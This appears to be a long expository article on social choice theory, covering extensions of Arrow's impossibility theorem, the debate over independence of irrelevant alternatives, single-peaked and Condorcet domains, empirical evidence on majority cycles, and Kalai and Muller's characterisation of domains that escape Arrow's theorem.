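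The rule does give every person a veto, however, and the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1969 that some form of veto power is unavoidable. Gibbard (2014), in *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma*, calls the only possible rules liberum veto oligarchies. Under such a rule, the members of a unique group, the oligarchy, get their way whenever they agree. If one member strictly prefers x to y, society never ranks y above x, so when two members disagree, society is indifferent.

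The argument that decisiveness spreads to every pair still holds, because it uses only strict preferences. The division into A and B no longer works, because its second case combined b P c with a possible tie between c and a. Its replacement is a proof that if groups G and H are decisive, so is the group K of people who belong to both. Let K rank the alternatives abc, the rest of G cab, the rest of H bca, and everyone else cba. All of G ranks a above b and all of H ranks b above c, so a P b and b P c, and therefore a P c. Only K ranks a above c, so K is decisive. K cannot be empty, because then everyone would rank c above a while the social preference was a P c.

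In a finite population, the people who belong to every decisive group therefore form the smallest decisive group, which *Arrovian juntas* identifies with the oligarchy. To see that each member k has a veto, suppose society ranks y above x at some profile where k ranks x above y. Change k's ordering to xzy, and let everyone else put z below x and y without changing how they rank those two. Independence preserves y P x, and weak Pareto gives x P z, so y P z. But k ranks z above y and everyone else ranks y above z, so everyone except k would form a decisive group, which is impossible because k belongs to every decisive group.

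Arrow's dictator is an oligarchy with one member. If two oligarchs had the rankings abc and cab, society would have to rank a above b and tie c with both, which is impossible in an ordering. Blair and Pollak, in *Collective rationality and dictatorship*, proved that Arrow's result still holds when social preferences need only form a semiorder, which is slightly weaker than an ordering. In a semiorder, alternatives can tie because the difference between them is too small to notice, but no alternative can tie with both ends of a chain such as a P b P c. With at least four alternatives, two oligarchs with the rankings abcd and dabc would violate this condition, because society would rank a above b and b above c, yet tie d with both a and c.

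### When society only has to avoid cycles

An even weaker requirement is that social preference be acyclic, which means that society never strictly prefers x to y, y to z, and so on back to x. This still guarantees that any finite set of alternatives contains at least one that no other beats. There need not be a dictator or an oligarchy, but under further conditions someone must still have a veto.

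*General possibility theorems for group decisions* (Mas-Colell and Sonnenschein, 1972) added positive responsiveness, the condition from May's theorem under which one person's switch breaks a tie. Ferejohn and Grether's *Some new impossibility theorems* (1977) summarises the result as follows. If social preference is acyclic at every profile and the rule satisfies Pareto, independence and positive responsiveness, then some individual has a veto over every pair, meaning that whenever that person strictly prefers x to y, society ranks x at least as high as y.

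The theorem requires at least four people. Suppose three people with strict orderings decide each pair by a rule that favours the alternative earlier in the alphabet. That alternative ranks above the other if at least two people prefer it, ties if one does, and ranks below if nobody does. Nobody has a veto, since any two people can put a above b. Nor can society rank a above b, b above c and c above a. The first two rankings need two supporters each, so at least one of the three people supports both and prefers a to c, but society puts c above a only if everyone prefers c to a. The opposite cycle is impossible too. With four people, the same rule can produce a cycle. If two people hold cab and two hold bca, society ranks a above b and b above c, because each ranking has two supporters, and c above a, because all four prefer c to a.

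Positive responsiveness is demanding in a large group, where most people would accept that one vote may not break a tie. In 1977, Julian Blau and Rajat Deb replaced it with neutrality and monotonicity, the condition that extra support never harms an alternative. Holliday and Kelley (2021), in *Escaping Arrow's Theorem*, report Blau and Deb's result that however the population is divided into groups, at least one group has a veto if there are no more groups than alternatives. When there are at least as many alternatives as people, each person can be a group, so some individual has a veto. Blair and Pollak (1982), in *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules*, required only acyclicity and Arrow's conditions of unrestricted domain, weak Pareto and independence. They found that if alternatives outnumber people, someone can veto at least a critical number of pairwise decisions, a number that depends on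 how many people and alternatives there are.

Holliday and Kelley also give a supermajority rule that shows how quickly this becomes impractical. With m alternatives, x ranks above y only if more than (m − 1)/m of those who are not indifferent between them prefer x. For three alternatives the threshold is two-thirds, so the three-way cycle becomes a tie. For ten alternatives it is 90 per cent, so in a group of ten people, none of them indifferent, any one person can block a decision.

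### Wilson's theorem

In 1972 Robert Wilson studied Arrow's theorem without the Pareto condition. Arrow's other assumptions then allow rules that ignore everybody, such as a fixed ordering. Wilson still required that no strict social ranking be fixed in advance, so for any two alternatives x and y, society must rank x above y at some profile. Holliday and Kelley, who also credit Yasusuke Murakami (1968), state that with at least three alternatives, an unrestricted domain and independence, a functional that meets this requirement has either a dictator or an inverse dictator, a person whose every strict preference society reverses.

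The version in Bordes and colleagues requires only that, for any x and y, society rank x at least as high as y at some profile. This allows one more possibility, that society is always indifferent between all alternatives. Without this requirement, the alternatives fall into blocks whose ranking against one another is the same at every profile. Any block of three or more alternatives has a dictator or an inverse dictator, or society is always indifferent among its alternatives.

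Weak Pareto therefore excludes fewer rules in Arrow's theorem than it seems to. It excludes the inverse dictator and the rules that ignore people's preferences, but independence and the requirement of a social ordering already exclude almost everything else. Bengt Hansson showed in 1969 that if a functional satisfies independence, treats people alike and treats alternatives alike, then it declares a tie between all alternatives at every profile.

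### Infinite populations

The proof divides a decisive group until one person remains. In an infinite population the divisions may never end, and Fishburn proved in 1970 that Arrow's conditions are then compatible. Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann explained the result in 1972 by describing the whole family of decisive groups. Under Arrow's conditions, this family is an ultrafilter:

- The whole population is decisive, and the empty group is not.
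- Any group that contains a decisive group is decisive.
- The people common to two decisive groups form a decisive group.
- For any group, either it or everyone outside it is decisive.

*Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) uses ultrafilters to prove Arrow's theorem. Every ultrafilter on a finite set contains a group with only one member, and that person is the dictator. On an infinite set, some ultrafilters contain no finite group. If society ranks x above y exactly when the people who do so form a group in such an ultrafilter, the social ranking is always an ordering and nobody is a dictator.

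An infinite population only barely avoids a dictator. If the people are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, either the odd-numbered or the even-numbered people are decisive as a group, although only their labels distinguish the two groups. If the odd-numbered group is decisive, we can split it by taking every second member, and one of the two halves will again be decisive. After twenty divisions, the decisive group contains only one person in 1,048,576, yet it can overrule everyone else. Kirman and Sondermann wrote of "invisible dictators". The proof that such ultrafilters exist relies on a form of the axiom of choice and does not construct one, so nobody could write down the rule and use it.

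### The dispute over independence

Suppose Ann and Bob are ranking twenty sites for a clinic. Ann puts site a first and site b last, while Bob puts b seventh and a eighth. Ann seems to care more about the difference. Independence requires society to rank a and b as it would if Ann had put a just above b and Bob had put b first and a last. The main objection to independence is that it discards evidence about the strength of preferences, in a framework that already has very little of it.

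Defenders of independence reply that gaps in rank are poor evidence of how strongly people feel. The eighteen sites between a and b on Ann's list could all be on one street, so the nineteen places separating a from b may reflect only a short walk. Bob could rank a and b next to each other even though he can reach only one of them. Adding near-copies of an option to the list also widens gaps without changing how anybody feels. Arrow's own reason for independence was that even accurate measurements of strength would not help, because nothing fixes how much stronger Ann's preference must be to outweigh Bob's. Sen later confirmed part of this by proving that measurable utilities do not avoid the theorem unless they are also comparable between people.

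The incentive argument for independence applies here too, because people who know that gaps count have a reason to exaggerate them. The political scientist Iain McLean wrote in 2003 that without independence "you have gross manipulability". His claim has some support in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, according to which proofs of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, the standard result on strategic voting, systematically link manipulation to violations of independence.

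These replies work well against the Borda count, which treats every step on every list as equally important, but they do not show that gaps carry no information. If a list covers a wide range of options and nobody has padded it, a gap of nineteen places is more likely to reflect a strong preference than a gap of one. Independence requires always ignoring such evidence, which is a much stronger policy than treating it with caution.

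In 1963 Arrow also defended independence on the ground that we cannot observe preferences about unavailable alternatives. Gerry Mackie's example of the 2000 American presidential election shows the limits of this defence. It seems right that a social ranking of Gore and Bush should not depend on how voters rank either of them against Abraham Lincoln. But independence also excludes voters' rankings of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot, and those were as observable as any others. Gibbard (2014), in *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions*, separates two requirements that help explain how an argument about unavailable alternatives comes to exclude preferences about available ones. Independence, in Gibbard's sense, means that preferences about unavailable alternatives do not affect the choice. Fixity means that one social preference relation determines the choice, whatever is available. If only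 Gore and Bush were available, independence would exclude information about Nader. Fixity then requires the same ranking of Gore and Bush in the election in which Nader did run.

Holliday and Kelley have an objection that does not involve strength of preference at all. Compare two profiles for three people:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone ranks c last | abc | bac | abc |
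| Majority cycle | abc | bca | cab |

Persons 1 and 3 prefer a to b at both profiles, and person 2 prefers b to a. At the profile that produces a majority cycle, a rule that treats people alike and alternatives alike must either reproduce the cycle or rank no alternative above another. If we rule out cycles, independence implies that society cannot rank a or b above the other at the second profile either, even though a has a two-to-one majority over b there and everyone ranks c last. Majority rule keeps independence and accepts the cycle, but then society has no best alternative at the first profile.

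One response to Arrow's theorem separates an alternative's advantage from the standard it has to meet. The advantage of a over b depends only on how people rank a and b, as independence requires, while the standard depends on the rest of the profile. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (2020) examines Split Cycle, a voting method in which a majority victory counts unless it has the smallest margin in some majority cycle. Suppose a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each by one vote. All three victories are tied for the smallest margin, so none counts. If everyone instead ranks c last and keeps the same ranking of a and b, there is no cycle, so a ranks above b.

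Rules of this kind give up both the social ordering and strict independence. Holliday and Kelley point out that impossibility theorems still follow from relaxing only independence to its usual weaker form, or only the ordering to acyclicity. Under these rules, a change in people's views about c can turn a strict ranking of a and b into no ranking, but it cannot reverse the ranking, though it could under the Borda count.

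## Domains on which majority rule gives an ordering

Arrow's theorem does not rule out majority rule on a domain without majority cycles. The 204 strict profiles from earlier form one such domain, but they have nothing else in common. A more useful restriction describes what people's preferences are like, which gives some reason to expect it to hold before anyone votes. The Scottish economist Duncan Black published the best-known restriction of this kind in 1948, and Arrow discovered it independently.

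### Single-peaked preferences

Black considered alternatives that lie on a line, such as possible tax rates. A person's strict ordering is single-peaked on the line if they rank y above z whenever y lies between their favourite and z. Someone with such an ordering whose favourite rate is 20 per cent must rank 40 per cent above 70 per cent, but may rank 10 per cent above or below either of them, because 10 per cent is on the other side of their favourite.

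Arrow's definition requires that nobody rank an alternative below two others that lie on opposite sides of it. Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022) prove in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* that the two definitions are equivalent. If y lies between x and z and somebody ranks it below both, then y also lies between their favourite and one of x and z, and they prefer that more distant alternative to y.

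On the line a, b, c, the orderings abc, bac, bca and cba are single-peaked. The other two, acb and cab, put b last even though it is in the middle. With m alternatives, 2^(m−1) orderings are single-peaked, because last place must go to one of the two ends of the line, the next-to-last place to one of the two ends of what remains, and so on until one alternative is left. For ten alternatives, this is 512 orderings out of 3,628,800.

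The five-person profile from earlier, with three people holding abc and two holding bca, is single-peaked on the line a, b, c. The cycle profile of abc, bca and cab is not single-peaked on any line. Each alternative comes last for somebody, so whichever one we put in the middle, somebody ranks it below both its neighbours.

Suppose an odd number of people have strict orderings that are all single-peaked on the same line. Majority rule then returns an ordering:

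1. No pair can tie, so if the majority relation is not transitive, some three alternatives form a cycle.
2. One of the three, y, lies between the other two on the line. In the cycle, y loses to one of them, x, and x loses to the other, z.
3. Any two majorities of the same group have at least one member in common. So somebody ranks z above x and x above y.
4. That person ranks y below both x and z, which single-peakedness rules out.

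The winner is the favourite of the median voter, the person in the middle when people line up in order of their favourites. It beats any alternative to its left because the median voter and everyone further right prefer it. The same argument, with left and right swapped, shows that it beats any alternative to its right. At the five-person profile the favourites are a, a, a, b and b, so a wins.

The social ordering as a whole need not match any one person's. If three people hold abcd, bcda and cbad, which are all single-peaked on the line a, b, c, d, majority rule returns bcad, which none of them holds. This can happen because a different person may be the median voter once b is set aside. But the social ordering is always single-peaked on the same line.

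Single-peaked profiles form a product domain if the line is fixed. With three people and three alternatives, 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 strict profiles are single-peaked on the line a, b, c, and they include every combination of the four admissible orderings. If the line can differ between profiles, as long as everyone in a profile shares it, the number rises to 168 and the domain is no longer a product.

### Even numbers and phantom voters

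With an even number of people, majority rule can fail to give an ordering even if everyone's preferences are single-peaked. Suppose two people hold bac and two hold cba. Everyone prefers b to a, but the group splits evenly between a and c and between b and c. Majority rule therefore ranks b above a but ties c with both, which is not an ordering. Transitivity fails here only because of the ties, since strict majority preference is still transitive, as Elkind and colleagues note of single-peaked profiles in general.

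One remedy is to add a phantom voter, a fixed single-peaked ordering that counts as an extra ballot at every profile. If the phantom's ordering is bac, the two ties become victories by 3 to 2 and the social ordering is bac. The total number of ballots is now odd, so majority rule always gives an ordering. The rule still satisfies independence because the phantom's ballot is fixed, and it still satisfies weak Pareto because one phantom cannot outvote two or more people who agree. However, whoever chooses the phantom's ordering decides every tie in advance.

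Hervé Moulin used phantoms more generally in 1980 to choose a single point on a line. With n people, his rules add n − 1 phantoms at fixed points and select the median of all 2n − 1 positions. Suppose three people want to spend 10, 20 and 90 per cent of a budget on parks. Their own median is 20. Phantoms at one-third and two-thirds of the budget move the outcome to 33⅓ per cent, closer to the average of 40. If both phantoms are at zero, the outcome is the lowest proposal, 10 per cent.

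Nobody can gain by lying under these rules. If a person wants less than the selected amount, asking for even less changes nothing, and asking for more either leaves the outcome unchanged or raises it further. Moulin proved that, on a fixed line, these are the only rules that treat people alike, never choose something that everyone likes less than an available alternative, and give nobody a reason to misreport.

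### Sen's value restriction

The proof of transitivity used only one fact about each set of three alternatives, that nobody ranks the middle one last. In 1966 Sen replaced this with a weaker requirement. A profile is value-restricted if, for every three alternatives, at least one of them is never first, never second or never third among the three in anyone's ordering. Different triples may satisfy the requirement in different ways:

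- **Never third.** Every single-peaked profile has this property, because nobody puts the middle alternative last.
- **Never first.** People who live along a road are ranking sites for a polluting factory, and each likes a site better the further it is from their home in either direction. Nobody's first choice is the middle one of three sites.
- **Never second.** Everyone ranks cities by continent first, though they disagree about which continent is better. Among Lisbon, Madrid and Calgary, Calgary comes either first or last.

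Value restriction prevents majority cycles. If majorities prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a, then any two of these majorities share a member. Someone in the first and second must have the ranking abc, someone in the second and third bca, and someone in the third and first cab. Each alternative is then ranked first by one of these three people, second by another, and last by the third, so the profile is not value-restricted.

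Majority rule can produce an ordering from a single profile that violates value restriction. If three people hold abc, one holds bca and one holds cab, the result is abc, because the three who hold abc are a majority. But on a product domain where everyone has the same list of admissible orderings and the number of people is odd and at least three, value restriction is necessary as well as sufficient for majority rule to give an ordering at every profile. If the list contains abc, bca and cab, some profile in the domain produces a cycle. With five people, this happens when two hold abc, two hold bca and one holds cab.

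### Single-crossing preferences

Sometimes it is more natural to line up the people than the alternatives. A profile is single-crossing if we can line people up so that, for every pair x and y, everyone who prefers x stands on one side of everyone who prefers y. Economists use this condition in models of income tax. If one person prefers the higher of two tax rates, everyone with a lower income plausibly does too, since they gain more from redistribution.

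For an odd number of people, the majority ordering is then the complete ordering of the person in the middle of the line. If that person prefers x to y, so does everyone on at least one side of them, and together they form a majority. Single-peaked profiles don't guarantee this, as the example with bcad showed.

Neither single-peakedness nor single-crossing implies the other. The orderings abc, cab and cba are single-crossing in that sequence, but each alternative comes last once, so they are not single-peaked on any line. The orderings abcd, abdc, bacd and badc are all single-peaked on the line c, b, a, d, but no sequence makes them single-crossing. Such a sequence would have to place the first two people, who alone prefer a to b, together at one end, and also the first and third, who alone prefer c to d. Both conditions imply value restriction, and a single-crossing profile is also single-peaked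 if someone ranks each alternative first.

Majority rule can have a dictator on a single-crossing domain. Suppose people's positions on the line are fixed by their incomes, and D contains only profiles that are single-crossing in that sequence. The person with the median income is then the same at every profile, and majority rule always returns their ordering, so they meet the definition of a dictator even though their vote counts the same as anyone else's. If people can instead hold any ordering from a common single-crossing list, different people occupy the middle position at different profiles, and majority rule has no dictator unless the list is trivially small.

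### Condorcet domains

A Condorcet domain is a set of strict orderings for which majority rule returns an ordering whenever an odd number of people each choose an ordering from the set. One example is the set of all strict orderings that are single-peaked on a fixed line. A larger set gives people more freedom, so mathematicians have asked how large a Condorcet domain can be.

A Condorcet domain on three alternatives contains at most four strict orderings. The six possible orderings form two cycles, {abc, bca, cab} and {acb, cba, bac}, and the domain must omit at least one ordering from each. The 3 × 3 = 9 ways to omit exactly one from each correspond to the nine ways of forbidding one alternative from one position.

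| Alternatives | All strict orderings | Largest single-crossing set | Single-peaked on a line | Largest Condorcet domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 24 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 5 | 120 | 11 | 16 | 20 |
| 6 | 720 | 16 | 32 | 45 |
| 7 | 5,040 | 22 | 64 | 100 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 29 | 128 | 224 |

In the 1970s Johnson conjectured that no Condorcet domain could be larger than the single-peaked one, but this is false even for four alternatives. Fishburn later found a method that produces larger domains. It numbers the alternatives along a line and restricts how voters may rank the middle member of each triple. If that member's number is even, no voter may rank it first of the three, and if its number is odd, no voter may rank it last. With a, b, c and d numbered 1 to 4, nine orderings meet these conditions: abcd, acbd, acdb, cabd, cadb, cdab, cdba, dcab and dcba.

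Much of the recent work is computational. *Condorcet Domains of Degree at most Seven* (2023) extended a complete enumeration from five alternatives to seven. For eight, *The Largest Condorcet Domains on 8 Alternatives* (2023) proved that the maximum size is 224 orderings, two more than Fishburn's method gives. Nobody knows the exact maximum for nine or more. *A heuristic search algorithm for discovering large Condorcet domains* (2023) reported a set of 2,349 orderings for 11 alternatives. *Improved lower bounds for the maximum size of Condorcet domains* (Karpov, Markström and colleagues, 2026) has since raised the largest known size for every number of alternatives from 9 to 25.

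Karpov and colleagues searched for large sets on 9 to 20 alternatives by starting from large sets with one alternative fewer. They took two of these sets, each missing a different alternative, and checked that both impose the same conditions on the alternatives they share. They then looked for the best conditions on the remaining triples, which contain both of the missing alternatives. Repeating this step from the largest sets found so far produced each new record. They also used the new sets to show that the maximum size for m alternatives grows at least as fast as 2.198 to the power m, up to a constant factor.

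That growth is slow compared with growth in the total number of orderings. For eight alternatives, a common list of admissible orderings that protects majority rule from cycles can contain at most 224 of the 40,320. This is a severe restriction for anyone who thinks a collective procedure should accept any ranking a person might hold. The largest sets are also hard to interpret. People might hold single-peaked preferences because they place the alternatives on a shared line, but it is hard to imagine why a population would follow Fishburn's alternating conditions. These limits apply only to majority rule, since other functionals can satisfy Arrow's conditions on some domains where majorities cycle.

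### Two or more dimensions

Many decisions involve more than one quantity. Suppose a town must decide how many millions to spend on parks and on roads, and each resident prefers budgets closer to their own ideal. Proposal a spends nothing on either, b spends 6 on parks and nothing on roads, and c spends 3 on parks and 5 on roads. The table gives the squared distance from each resident's ideal to each proposal.

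| Ideal budget (parks, roads) | To a | To b | To c | Ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 4 | 16 | 26 | abc |
| (5, 2) | 29 | 5 | 13 | bca |
| (2, 4) | 20 | 32 | 2 | cab |

All three people judge budgets in the same way and agree about what the two dimensions are, yet they form the majority cycle.

Even with compromises added to the list, every possible budget loses to some other. For example, the first two people prefer 3 for parks and 1 for roads to the median ideal of 2 and 2, because it is closer to both of their ideals. The three ideals form a triangle, and no point lies on all three of its sides. So any budget is off at least one side, and moving it to the nearest point on that side brings it closer to the ideals at both ends. If the ideals lay on one line, the median ideal would be on all three connecting segments, so no other budget would be closer to two of the ideals.

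In the 1970s the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that in votes of this kind, if every policy loses to some other, a series of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other. Whoever controls the agenda therefore has great influence over the outcome.

A natural definition of single-peakedness for several dimensions places the alternatives on several lines and forbids people from ranking y below both x and z only when y lies between them on every line. Elkind and colleagues prove that every profile on up to four alternatives satisfies this definition with two suitably chosen lines, and every profile on up to 16 does with three. The definition therefore permits majority cycles.

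### How often random rankings produce a cycle

If three people each pick one of the six strict orderings of three alternatives at random, they produce a cycle with probability 12/216, or about 5.6 per cent. As the number of people grows, the probability approaches

1/4 − (3/2π) arcsin(1/3) ≈ 0.088,

or about 8.8 per cent. The formula treats the three vote margins (a over b, b over c, and c over a) as normally distributed, with a correlation of −1/3 between any two of them. A cycle occurs when all three have the same sign. More alternatives raise the probability further.

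Real rankings are not random, and their departures from randomness can make majority cycles rarer or more common. Cycles almost never occur when most people share an ordering, but nearly every large sample produces one when it is drawn from a large population divided evenly between abc, bca and cab.

### Evidence from ranked ballots

In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) collected ranked ballots to test a new voting method and counted the contests with a majority winner, an alternative that beats every other head to head.

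| Source | Contests | With a majority winner | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1998–2024 | 538 | 536 | 99.6% |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 1,056 | 98.7% |
| Australian elections, 2015–2023 | 328 | 328 | 100% |
| Polls on a free online voting service | 22,309 | 16,425 | 73.6% |

The political elections have a majority winner much more often than random rankings would, but a majority winner does not guarantee a majority ordering. If one candidate beats everyone and the next three form a cycle, the contest is counted as a success in the table, although majority rule is not a functional on any domain that contains this profile. The share of profiles with a full majority ordering is therefore no higher than the share with a majority winner.

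Some of the failures, however, are ties rather than cycles. This probably matters most in the online polls, since those with a majority winner had only 33 ballots on average. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) separates the two cases in a varied collection that includes sports results. There, 86 per cent of the contests had a majority winner, and another 8 per cent had an alternative that was unbeaten but tied with at least one other. For rankings of cities, the figures were 37 and 28 per cent, so about a third had no unbeaten city. Elections with a handful of candidates and thousands of voters are evidently a favourable case for majority rule.

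Incomplete ballots are a further complication. According to *Proportionality in Practice* (2025), only 13 per cent of ballots in the Scottish data rank all the candidates or all but one. *Monotonicity Anomalies in Scottish Local Government Elections* (2023) describes one way to handle the rest, which is to assume that voters prefer the candidates they ranked to those they did not, and to assume nothing about how they compare the unranked ones. Under these assumptions, a voter who leaves two candidates off the ballot does not affect the comparison between them. If such voters had ranked everyone, their rankings might have removed some cycles and created others.

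Both American exceptions were close. In a Minneapolis council race in 2021, with roughly 10,000 voters, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. If eight of the voters who ranked Worlobah above Arab had done the opposite, Arab would have been the majority winner. In an Oakland school board race in 2022, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) describes the Oakland race as the first documented election without a majority winner in which voters could rank every candidate.

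### Are real preferences single-peaked?

Ballot data give limited support to the explanation that cycles are rare because most people's preferences are single-peaked. Elkind and colleagues report a study by Sui and co-authors (2013), who looked for pairs of lines on which as many voters as possible were single-peaked in a two-dimensional sense. The best pairs accounted for 47 to 65 per cent of voters in their election data, which is not an impressive fit for such a weak condition. Majority rule can still give an ordering without a good fit, because single-peakedness is sufficient for transitivity but not necessary, and a modest excess of people with similar orderings can outweigh a cycle among the rest.

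In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) asked whether discussion brings preferences closer to single-peakedness. They used nine deliberative polls. In such a poll, a random sample of citizens answers a questionnaire, receives balanced briefing materials, spends a weekend in moderated small groups and question sessions with experts, and answers the same questionnaire again. The polls covered thirteen issues with three to five alternatives each. Most concerned electricity supply in Texas, and the others included the Australian head of state, the British monarchy, and an airport and tax sharing in New Haven.

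The measure S is the largest share of participants whose orderings are single-peaked on the same line. If preferences are strict, any ordering of k alternatives is single-peaked on 2^(k−1) of the k! possible lines, so the average line fits a share 2^(k−1)/k! of the participants, and the best line fits at least that share. This minimum is 2/3 for three alternatives, 1/3 for four and 2/15 for five. An S of 0.7 is therefore close to the minimum for three alternatives but far above it for five.

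| Issues | Number | Average change in S |
|---|---|---|
| Little public attention beforehand | 7 | +0.141 |
| Moderate attention | 3 | +0.116 |
| High attention | 3 | −0.006 |
| All | 13 | +0.101 |

The average S across all the issues rose from about 0.51 to 0.61. The largest increase, from 0.515 to 0.803, was for sharing property-tax revenue between New Haven and its neighbours, where the options had a natural order from full local control to compulsory sharing. S fell from 0.828 to 0.776 on the Australian head of state, an issue that had already received heavy public attention.

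An index of agreement about first choices fell by 0.046 on average, so participants did not simply converge on the same favourite. List and colleagues suggest that people reached a "meta-agreement", in which they disagree about the best option but agree on the dimension that separates the options. In a debate about energy, for example, they may come to see coal, gas and wind as running from cheap and dirty to expensive and clean. The alternative explanation is that participants copied the rankings of politicians they trusted. The evidence against this is that S rose by 0.147 among those who scored well on factual questions afterwards and by only 0.052 among the others. This is suggestive, but participants were not randomly assigned to be well informed, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

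An experiment within the New Haven poll gives better evidence that discussion caused the change. Half the participants discussed the airport first, and the other half discussed tax sharing first. In each half, most or all of the increase on tax sharing came around when that half discussed it.

The study offers less evidence that deliberation removes cycles. List and colleagues report that each of the thirteen issues had an alternative that no other beat, both before and after deliberation, even where S was only 0.24, so there was no cycle at the top to remove. Their argument that a higher S protects against cycles relies on simulations, in which random profiles with a higher S were more likely to have such an alternative.

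Critics object that meta-agreement is a demanding kind of consensus. People have to accept the same dimension, place the options on it in the same order, and rank them by distance from their favourite. Someone whose main concern is dependence on foreign suppliers may rank domestic coal and local wind above imported gas, which puts the middle option last. A discussion that persuades more people to take that concern seriously can improve their understanding of the issue while making their preferences less single-peaked.

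## Which other restricted domains escape Arrow's theorem

A domain is Arrow-consistent if some functional, not necessarily majority rule, satisfies weak Pareto and independence on it and has no dictator.

For example, suppose people may hold any strict ordering of three alternatives except cba. Majority rule fails, because abc, bca and cab are all still available. Now fix the ordering bac in advance, and let society reverse a pair only when everyone prefers the reverse. This rule satisfies weak Pareto, independence and anonymity for any number of people. It also never produces a cycle:

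- Suppose society ranks a above b, b above c, and c above a. The first and third rankings depart from bac, so everyone prefers c to a and a to b. Then everyone also prefers c to b, and society ranks c above b after all.
- Suppose society ranks a above c, c above b, and b above a. Only the second ranking departs from bac, so everyone prefers c to b. The remaining orderings with c above b are acb and cab, and both put a above b, so society ranks a above b after all.

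The second argument depends on excluding cba, because if one person holds acb and another holds cba, the rule produces that cycle. So with three alternatives, omitting one of the six orderings is enough to escape Arrow's theorem. The rule is unattractive, though, because large groups rarely agree unanimously. The outcome is therefore nearly always bac, and whoever chose that ordering has more influence than any voter.

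### Decomposable domains

In *Characterization of Domains Admitting Nondictatorial Social Welfare Functions and Nonmanipulable Voting Procedures*, Kalai and Muller (1977) set out to identify every domain that escapes Arrow's theorem. Their result covers domains in which everyone's preferences come from the same set of strict orderings, and functionals whose social orderings are also strict.

They first show that a non-dictatorial functional exists for a large group exactly when one exists for two people. A rule for two people extends to a larger group if we apply it to persons 1 and 2 and ignore everyone else. Weak Pareto still holds, because any unanimous preference includes theirs. It is harder to show that a list of orderings which forces a dictator on two people also forces one on any larger group.

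It is therefore enough to study two people. Let W be the set of ordered pairs (x, y) for which society ranks x above y when person 1 prefers x and person 2 prefers y. By independence, society ranks x and y the same way at every profile with that disagreement. Weak Pareto settles the pairs on which they agree, so W describes the whole rule. Person 2 is a dictator if W is empty, and person 1 is a dictator if W contains every pair on which the two can disagree.

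Social orderings must be transitive, which restricts W. In the table, x, y and z stand for any three alternatives, and the first column shows how two admissible orderings rank them.

| Admissible orderings | If W contains | W must also contain |
|---|---|---|
| xyz and yzx | (x, y) | (x, z) |
| xyz and zxy | (y, z) | (x, z) |
| xyz and zyx | (x, y) and (y, z) | (x, z) |
| xyz and zyx | (x, z) | (x, y) or (y, z) |

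The first row follows from the profile in which person 1 has the ordering xyz and person 2 has yzx. Both prefer y to z, so society ranks y above z. If person 1 wins x over y, society also ranks x above y. It must then rank x above z, so person 1 wins that pair too.

A list of orderings is decomposable if some W that is neither empty nor complete meets all these requirements. Kalai and Muller proved that a non-dictatorial functional exists exactly when the list is decomposable.

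The five orderings other than cba pass this test. For two people, the rule based on bac gives W = {(b, a), (b, c), (a, c)}. The table could add a pair to this set only through the steps from (a, c) to (a, b) and from (b, a) to (c, a), and both steps need the ordering cba. If we readmit cba, the first two rows apply to every labelling of the alternatives. Then if W contains one pair, it must contain all six, just as decisiveness spread from one pair to all the others in the proof of Arrow's theorem. So W must be empty or complete, and the full list of six orderings fails the test.

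A longer list of allowed orderings can escape the theorem when a shorter one does not. If everyone must rank a fourth alternative d last, only 6 of the 24 orderings are allowed. There is still a dictator, because a, b and c form a free triple and nobody disagrees about d. If people may put d either first or last, the list grows to 12 orderings and escapes the theorem. People can now disagree about d, so person 1 can order a, b and c while person 2 decides where d goes, as in the counterexample to Arrow's first version of the theorem.

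Kalai and Ritz found a quicker sufficient test in 1978. A list is decomposable if it contains an inseparable pair. A pair (x, y) is inseparable if people can disagree about x and y, but nobody who ranks x above y puts anything between them. In the list without cba, the pair (c, a) is inseparable. The list with d first or last has no inseparable pair but is still decomposable, so some domains escape Arrow's theorem without passing this test.

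For longer lists, a computer can search for W. *Integer Programming and Arrovian Social Welfare Functions*, by Sethuraman, Teo and Vohra, expresses the question as an integer programme, a search for whole numbers that satisfy a set of inequalities. Each pair has a variable equal to 1 if person 1 wins it and 0 otherwise. The first row of the table then means that the variable for (x, y) cannot exceed the variable for (x, z). If society may declare ties, Busetto, Codognato and Tonin, in *Nondictatorial Arrovian Social Welfare Functions*, replace the condition with one they call strict decomposability.

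The test is weak, since a rule that ignores everyone except two people counts as non-dictatorial. Blair and Muller therefore asked, in *Essential aggregation procedures on restricted domains of preferences*, which domains allow a rule that gives every voter some power, and they derived Kalai and Muller's theorem as a corollary.

### Saturating domains and the local method

Economic problems usually involve infinitely many alternatives and preferences with ties, which makes it hard to search for W directly. In 1979 Kalai, Muller and Satterthwaite gave a condition under which such a search must fail. Call a pair of alternatives trivial if some individual can rank it in only one way. A product domain is saturating if it has at least two nontrivial pairs and any two of them are connected by a chain of free triples, each sharing two alternatives with the next. If a domain is saturating and everyone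 has the same admissible orderings, every functional that satisfies weak Pareto and independence has a dictator.

The proof is called the local method. Suppose the free triples {a, b, c}, {b, c, d} and {c, d, e} link the pair {a, b} to {d, e}.

1. People can rank a, b and c in every possible way, so Arrow's theorem gives a dictator on this triple.
2. The triple {b, c, d} also has a dictator. It must be the same person, because two different dictators could disagree about b and c, and society cannot follow both.
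3. The same argument carries this person's control to {c, d, e}, and along other chains to every nontrivial pair.
4. On a trivial pair, everyone has the same ranking because they share the same admissible orderings. If that ranking is strict, weak Pareto makes society adopt it, so the dictator prevails there too.

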